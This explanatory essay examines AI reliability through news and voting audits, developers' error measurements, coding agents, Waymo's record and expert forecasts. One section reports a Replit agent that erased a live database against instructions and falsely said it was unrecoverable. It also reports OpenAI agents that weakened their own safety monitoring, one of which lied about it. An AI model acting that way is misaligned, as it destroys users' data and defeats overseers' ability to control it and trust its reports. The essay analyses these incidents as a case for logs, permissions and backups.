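A chatbot's error rate is easier to judge when compared with that of the sources people would otherwise use. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. According to Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, the chatbots mostly corrected such falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Thirty questions on one theme can't settle which source is more reliable in general, but the results suggest that people who stop using chatbots won't necessarily be better informed.

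The share of people surveyed worldwide who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10%, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. If each user asks as many questions as before, the error rate has to fall by 30% to keep the total number of errors constant. Only 4% regularly click through to the original sources, so few readers check the answers.

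### Voting dates and polling places

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026). Of the answers collected in October, 14% were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot counted equally, the other four averaged about 7% or 8%.

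Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Software companies use this interface to build Claude into their products, while ordinary users use Anthropic's app or website. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the website. If so, any missing safeguards don't explain much of Claude's error rate. The best way to settle this would be to publish answers to the same questions from the developer interface and the website, collected on the same day.

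The dispute also shows that a model's name alone doesn't identify what a test measured. Without web search, even a model with excellent factual recall may give an outdated registration deadline if the date changed after its training.

Voting rules are a good example of the long tail. Deadlines, identification requirements and polling places differ between states or even neighbourhoods, so each fact matters to relatively few people. Correcting a wrong answer later can't always undo the harm, because someone who misses a deadline may be unable to vote. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers, though this will help future voters more than people who asked in October.

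As with the news audits, the 14% failure rate is for a tester's questions. Voters may ask easier questions or check the answer on an official website, but they may also ask vaguer questions than a professional tester would, without naming their state.

### What developers measure on their own traffic

Developers can estimate error rates on ordinary questions because they have records of what people ask. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI gave models web access, tested them on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT traffic, and had another model check the factual claims in their responses. GPT-5 with reasoning made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of its responses, compared with 22% for o3.

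GPT-5 did much worse on AA-Omniscience, where it had to answer hard questions without search. The difference supports the view that hard tests greatly overstate how often ordinary users encounter errors. But if 4.8% of responses contain a major error, that is still about 48,000 in every million.

The measurement is uncertain. Human reviewers of the same claims agreed with the checking model about 75% of the time, and OpenAI reported that the model often seemed to be right when the two disagreed. As with HalluHard's judge, the checking model's mistakes could distort a low error rate, but they should have less effect on a comparison between two models.

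In *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026), OpenAI used a harder sample, made up of prompts where users had reported factual errors. GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its whole responses were 18% less likely to contain an error. The second figure is smaller because a response contains an error if even one of its claims is false. For example, if each response makes ten claims and each claim independently has a 16% chance of being false, about 83% of responses contain an error. Reducing that chance by a third, to about 11%, lowers the share of responses with an error only to about 68%.

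These are relative improvements on prompts that had already caused trouble, so they don't measure how often a typical user gets a false answer. Users also report only the errors they notice, so a sample built from their reports will contain few of the plausible falsehoods that go unquestioned and are most likely to mislead people.

Companies choose which of these figures to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements without access to private conversations. Still, the responses measured are much closer to everyday use than those in most public tests. Absolute error rates, published regularly and measured with the same sampling method, would be some of the best evidence on whether hallucination has a floor in practice.

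### Programming with tests and review

Software companies keep detailed records of what happens to each piece of code, so an agent's work is easier to follow there than in most jobs. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise.

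If AI had produced more careless work, the share of changes reversed would probably have risen, so the constant share is good evidence that a company can use coding agents heavily without a collapse in quality. The number of reversals still grows with the number of changes, however. A team that used to merge 100 changes a week and undo two would now merge 200 and undo four. Someone has to find those extra faults, and the paper's title suggests that review is the bottleneck.

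Counting reversals also misses some faults, because a team may repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, or not discover the fault for a year. Since people had reviewed the code, the figure measures the combined reliability of agents, developers and the firm's checks, and can't show how often the agents' first attempts were wrong.

An even larger project relied on the same combination. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving about 535,000 lines of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude did this in 11 days, at a rate of nearly 49,000 lines a day. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours would get through only 28,800, so the engineer could not have checked the code mainly by reading it.

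A translation of a working program is unusually easy to check. The new version should do what the old one does, so a difference between them is probably a mistake. Tests written for the old version also apply to the new one, and Rust's compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. An agent can therefore find and correct most of its mistakes as it works.

Like the million-move puzzle, the Bun project shows that systems built on language models can complete long, exacting work. It is weak evidence of how often such projects succeed, because it is a single case and engineers are less likely to write about a failed rewrite. The task also had a known answer, since the new version could be compared with the old one, which isn't possible when a company asks for an entirely new product.

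### When an agent takes the wrong action

Some agents have caused damage that testing did not prevent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent not to make further changes without permission. According to Lemkin's public posts, the agent received empty results from a database query and then ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

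Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company then separated the databases that developers use for experiments from those that hold live data. This fix doesn't require a better model, because an agent without permission to delete live records can't delete them, however badly it misreads an empty result.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". This explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because the model produced it in the same way as its false statement about the backup. A log of the commands and their results is much better evidence.

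In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two recent incidents in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agent pursued its task too doggedly, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

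In both examples, an agent took a harmful action and then gave a false account of the situation. A manager who relies on an agent's own report is therefore exposed to both the wrong action and the hallucination that hides it. Separate logs and backups protect against both, as long as the agent can't alter them.

A single well-documented case can prove that a particular failure is possible with a particular set-up. This is enough to refute a claim that an agent never disobeys a restriction and to expose a missing safeguard, but not to show how often the failure occurs. News reports look much the same whether an agent erases a database once in ten thousand sessions or once in ten million, and they don't cover sessions in which an agent got the same empty result and stopped.

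Such a failure can be unacceptable even if it is rare. If an agent has a one in 100,000 chance per session of destroying data worth $1 million, the expected loss is $10 per session, which could exceed what the session is worth to the customer. A backup that reduces the damage to $1,000 would reduce the expected loss to one cent per session, even if the agent made just as many mistakes.

### Driverless cars and the construction zone

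Waymo's driverless cars are a different kind of system from chatbots and coding agents, but their safety record comes with a much better measure of total use. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

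On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year.

These facts are consistent because a system can perform well on average and still behave badly in rare situations that the average doesn't reveal. A construction closure with police cars across the road is a tiny part of 270 million miles, so even very bad behaviour there would barely affect the average. Because nobody was hurt, the incident would not appear in the injury statistics at all.

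A large fleet also encounters rare situations often. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so a problem that affects one ride in a million will come up about once every two weeks, though an individual driver might never encounter it in a lifetime.

The errors can also be correlated. When one human driver misreads a road sign, the next will often read it correctly, but cars that run the same software may all make the same mistake, as several did at the closure. Similarly, if a language model with millions of users gets a voting deadline wrong, it may repeat the error to everyone who asks.

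Waymo responded with a form of abstention. By mid-November its cars had stopped driving on freeways but still ran on city streets, where the company could offer most of its service. It could do this because a map shows exactly where the freeways are. A chatbot's developer can likewise block a few well-defined subjects, but has no comparable map of the rare questions the model will get wrong.

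## Surveys and stated views of researchers and practitioners

People who build or buy AI systems have to decide how far to trust them without knowing which questions the systems will get wrong. Surveys and public statements show how people make that judgement. Expert opinion is only indirect evidence of what is possible, but some experts have made predictions precise enough to check against later events.

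### Researchers' doubts in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About two thirds worked mainly in academia and a fifth in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Around 60% disagreed that either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved.

The summary of the answers doesn't define "soon" or specify what counts as solved. The report calls a system factual if it doesn't output false statements, so respondents might have disagreed because they expected chatbots to remain unreliable or because they thought no system would ever be perfect. Some of the other 40% may have had no opinion, so they weren't necessarily all optimists.

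Respondents could skip topics, and slightly over 55% answered the questions about reasoning. If the same share answered those about factuality, the 60% figure is based on about 260 people, with a sampling error of about six percentage points either way. Even the low end of that range is a majority, but the margin doesn't account for possible differences between the researchers who took part and those who didn't.

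AAAI also asked which research would improve factuality. New neural network architectures had the most support, with 73% of respondents rating them important or very important, compared with 70% for external fact-checking tools. Respondents could support research on new architectures without believing that the present ones cannot be fixed.

The report called factuality "far from solved" partly because the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of SimpleQA's questions correctly in December 2024. That evidence is out of date, since GPT-5 with web search later scored about 95%, but harder tests such as HalluHard have since given other reasons to doubt that factuality is solved.

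### Forecasting what experts will think

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks experts for forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts predicted what share of the panel would call each of several faults a serious limitation of the best AI systems at the end of 2030.

| Fault | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | 55% | 30–70% |
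| Limited ability to generalise | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |

The 35% is a prediction about opinion, not the probability that hallucination will remain a serious problem. The two are easy to confuse. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but a reader objected that the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid-progress description.

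Metacognition here includes knowing what one doesn't know, so the panel expected more people to complain about models' poor self-knowledge than about the hallucinations it helps to cause. This makes sense if retrieval and checkers catch errors that the model can't recognise, and several panelists gave that reason for their low hallucination forecasts. Those with higher forecasts expected hallucination to remain a constraint in medicine and law. Only 63 of the 277 were computer scientists. The rest were economists, industry professionals and staff at policy think tanks.

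*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, and that different framings produce substantially different answers. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks.

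*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) surveyed AI practitioners and the public and found that inaccurate information was among the most pressing concerns, as it had been in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey. Only 33% of the practitioners viewed AI's long-term impact favourably, compared with 56% of Pew's experts, and this large difference in optimism makes the surveys' agreement about inaccuracy more convincing. The agreement shows that the problem still worried people in 2026, but it doesn't show that they thought it was permanent.

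Worry can also increase while the technology improves, perhaps because people who use a tool more have more chances to see it fail. Wilkins reports that 51% of scientists polled by the academic publisher Wiley in 2024 were worried about hallucinations, and that scientists' trust in AI fell the following year.

### How much freedom practitioners give agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that build agents and collected 306 survey responses for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They based their main results on the 86 responses about agents that were in use or on trial.

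Most of these agents had little freedom. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent helps clinicians get insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, checking whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifying risks, always in that order. Another investigates faults in live software and writes reports for engineers, but has no permission to change anything.

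Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle. In their survey, 38% of practitioners gave top priority to "core technical performance", compared with 17% for compliance. That category also covers robustness and scalability, so the figure doesn't isolate reliability. The interviews are stronger evidence, because teams said they restricted their agents to keep them reliable.

Some of the percentages come from very few people. For example, 74% of teams relied on people to check outputs, but only 31 respondents answered that question. The study also focuses on agents that reached users or trials, so it shows how teams work around unreliability but not how many projects were abandoned because of it.

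The interviews also revealed a kind of brittleness that benchmarks rarely measure. Developers adjust an agent's instructions and tests to the habits of a particular model, so switching to a newer, more capable model can break the agent. For this reason, some teams keep old models running alongside new ones.

Studies from 2026 suggest that companies were still cautious. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) rated 12 companies on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5, based on the most advanced practice each used in production. Seven were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and one at Level 3. At Level 2, agents did limited jobs such as reviewing code or analysing logs, and people or tests checked the results before anyone relied on them. Participants also worried about losing track of their own code as agents produced it faster than people could review it.

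Individual programmers often allow agents more autonomy. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners who could report more than one habit, 52.3% checked the result after the agent had finished, 40.2% let it run with little monitoring and 30.8% reviewed its changes step by step. Light supervision is poor evidence that agents are reliable, because 42.1% sometimes reduced or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning for reasons such as lack of time or fatigue.

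Reliability isn't the most common complaint in every profession. *Beyond Automation* (2026) surveyed penetration testers, who look for security holes by attacking systems with the owner's permission. Of the 159 who used language models, 47.8% named limits on resources and services as a constraint, and 36.5% named limits on capability and reliability. One possible reason is that a tester can check many of a model's suggestions by trying the attack, whereas an insurance agent's mistake may be noticed only when a patient's approval is late.

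### Whether the architecture is at fault

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks of this general kind are unreliable because they don't keep separate records of individual things. *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) gives the example of a network that learns that someone's aunt won the lottery and may then wrongly extend this to people who resemble her. On this view, a chatbot invents a detail about an obscure person because that detail tends to be true of similar people. Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit facts and rules.

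Yann LeCun objects to producing text token by token because errors can compound. He would replace this with systems that use an internal model of the world to predict the consequences of possible actions, then choose among those actions. The forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* claims that language models have made no progress at all on several basic problems, including reliability.

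That last claim is wrong. Invented references have nearly disappeared from some tests, and agents complete far longer tasks than they did in early 2025. Marcus's mechanism is more plausible because it fits the remaining errors about rare facts. The singleton theory leads to a similar prediction, since a network with no record of a person can only base its output on what similar people are like.

Developers can adopt Marcus's remedy without abandoning language models. Agents already use databases and proof checkers, which store facts and rules explicitly. Marcus regards the success of such combinations as support for neurosymbolic AI, while defenders of language models can point out that the neural network still performs most of the task. Much of this dispute is about whether to credit the model or the system around it, which matters little to users who only want a correct answer.

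Contrary to LeCun, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue in the AI Frontiers essay *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that the remaining progress toward human-level AI mostly requires ordinary research and engineering. They identify visual processing and continual learning (learning from experience after deployment) as the largest remaining gaps. The gap in visual processing is consistent with Google DeepMind's later finding that most errors on its easy questions were visual. The gap in continual learning is a concern for the long tail, because a system that can't learn on the job will keep making the same mistake about an unusual customer or a company's odd filing system until someone gives it a note or retrains it.

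### Whether better incentives would be enough

Adam Kalai and colleagues regard hallucinations as ordinary statistical errors that persist because tests reward guessing. Experiments that penalize wrong answers support this view, though penalties can't remove errors that a model makes with no sign of doubt.

*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists reliability among eight barriers to automating most mental work, but suggests that hallucinations may sometimes result from training that rewards confident claims rather than from a lack of ability. AISI mostly interviewed experts who think scaling up language models could be enough to produce human-level AI, so its interviews can't show how common that view is.

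Andrej Karpathy's "march of nines" is more about the work needed to remove errors than about their cause. In the October 2025 interview, he recalled a faultless ride in an early Waymo car about a decade earlier, which had made driverless cars seem very close. The lesson was that a perfect demonstration may be only the first nine, meaning 90% reliability.

One objection is that mistakes in driving are unusually dangerous, whereas a programmer can run tests and undo a bad change. Karpathy answered that mistakes in some software are serious too, since one could expose the personal data of millions of people. A better objection is that even if each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, it needn't take the same amount of time. Each nine could take less time than the last if AI agents do more of the work, provided that they can do the slow part, which includes finding the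 rare failures.

### Whether models already make fewer errors than people

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2025 that AI models probably hallucinate less than people, but in more surprising ways. People often misremember things and rarely cite a source in conversation.

Whether a model or a person hallucinates less can depend on whether one counts false statements or the share of answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 gives about 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones per 100 questions on AA-Omniscience. A person who answered five correctly, got two wrong and admitted to not knowing the other 93 would make fewer false statements, but a larger share of their answers would be wrong (two in seven, or 29%, against about 13%).

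Surprising errors also take more work to catch. An editor knows which mistakes a tired reporter tends to make and where to look for them, but may not think to check whether a quotation exists. A model could therefore need more checking than a person even if its error rate is lower.

Leaders of AI companies have an incentive to be optimistic, but they also see models before release. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that most experts predicted much less progress than these leaders did. Events since then have given each side some support.

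### Forecasts that events have tested

In April 2024, Fortune asked Raza Habib, a former Google researcher, how long it would take to solve hallucination. Habib answered, "Within a year," reasoning that models are well calibrated before developers train them on human preferences, so developers only had to preserve that calibration.

The forecast was wrong. A year later, OpenAI's o3 gave false answers on PersonQA twice as often as its predecessor. Habib's diagnosis is better supported, since GPT-4's calibration did get worse during post-training. But even a well-calibrated model may guess if its training rewards guessing.

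Sceptics have also been wrong, mostly about what AI can do. In LEAP's 2025 survey, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. One of these seven famous mathematics problems had already been solved. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

Events forecast at 10% should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise doesn't prove that the estimate was bad. The reasons behind the forecasts are easier to judge. Some panelists with low forecasts argued that language models could only apply known techniques and that a solution would need an entirely new architecture. The proof refutes that. Panelists with high forecasts had stressed that mathematics is easy to verify and that models could work with tools such as Lean, which is how the proof was produced.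 Their reasoning supports much less confidence about subjects without a proof checker.

Forecasts about agents have also become outdated quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts predicted the longest task that an AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The best result when the survey opened on April 20 was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

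The same experts gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. This may already have happened. The newest models reportedly have a 50% horizon of about a working week, so their 80% horizon could be about 13 hours or under three, depending on which earlier estimate of the gap between the two horizons applies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after an earlier LEAP survey closed, a model matched the experts' 2030 forecast for a hard programming benchmark. But the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that people who made predictions about 2025 were about right on benchmarks, though they underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue.

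### Changes of mind in 2026

LEAP systematically tracks changing views by repeating questions to some of the same people. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, its panelists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

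Of the participants who answered both surveys, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The second survey closed in May, so it also came before the Riemann proof and most of the other results of late 2026.

Someone who raises their rating of AI's impact could also hold any view about hallucination. An economist might raise their forecast because agents can now do longer tasks, but still expect people to check the results in 2040. Khoja also became more confident, writing in a later note to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that newer models had strengthened the essay's forecast of a 50% chance of near-human scores across its ten abilities by the end of 2028.
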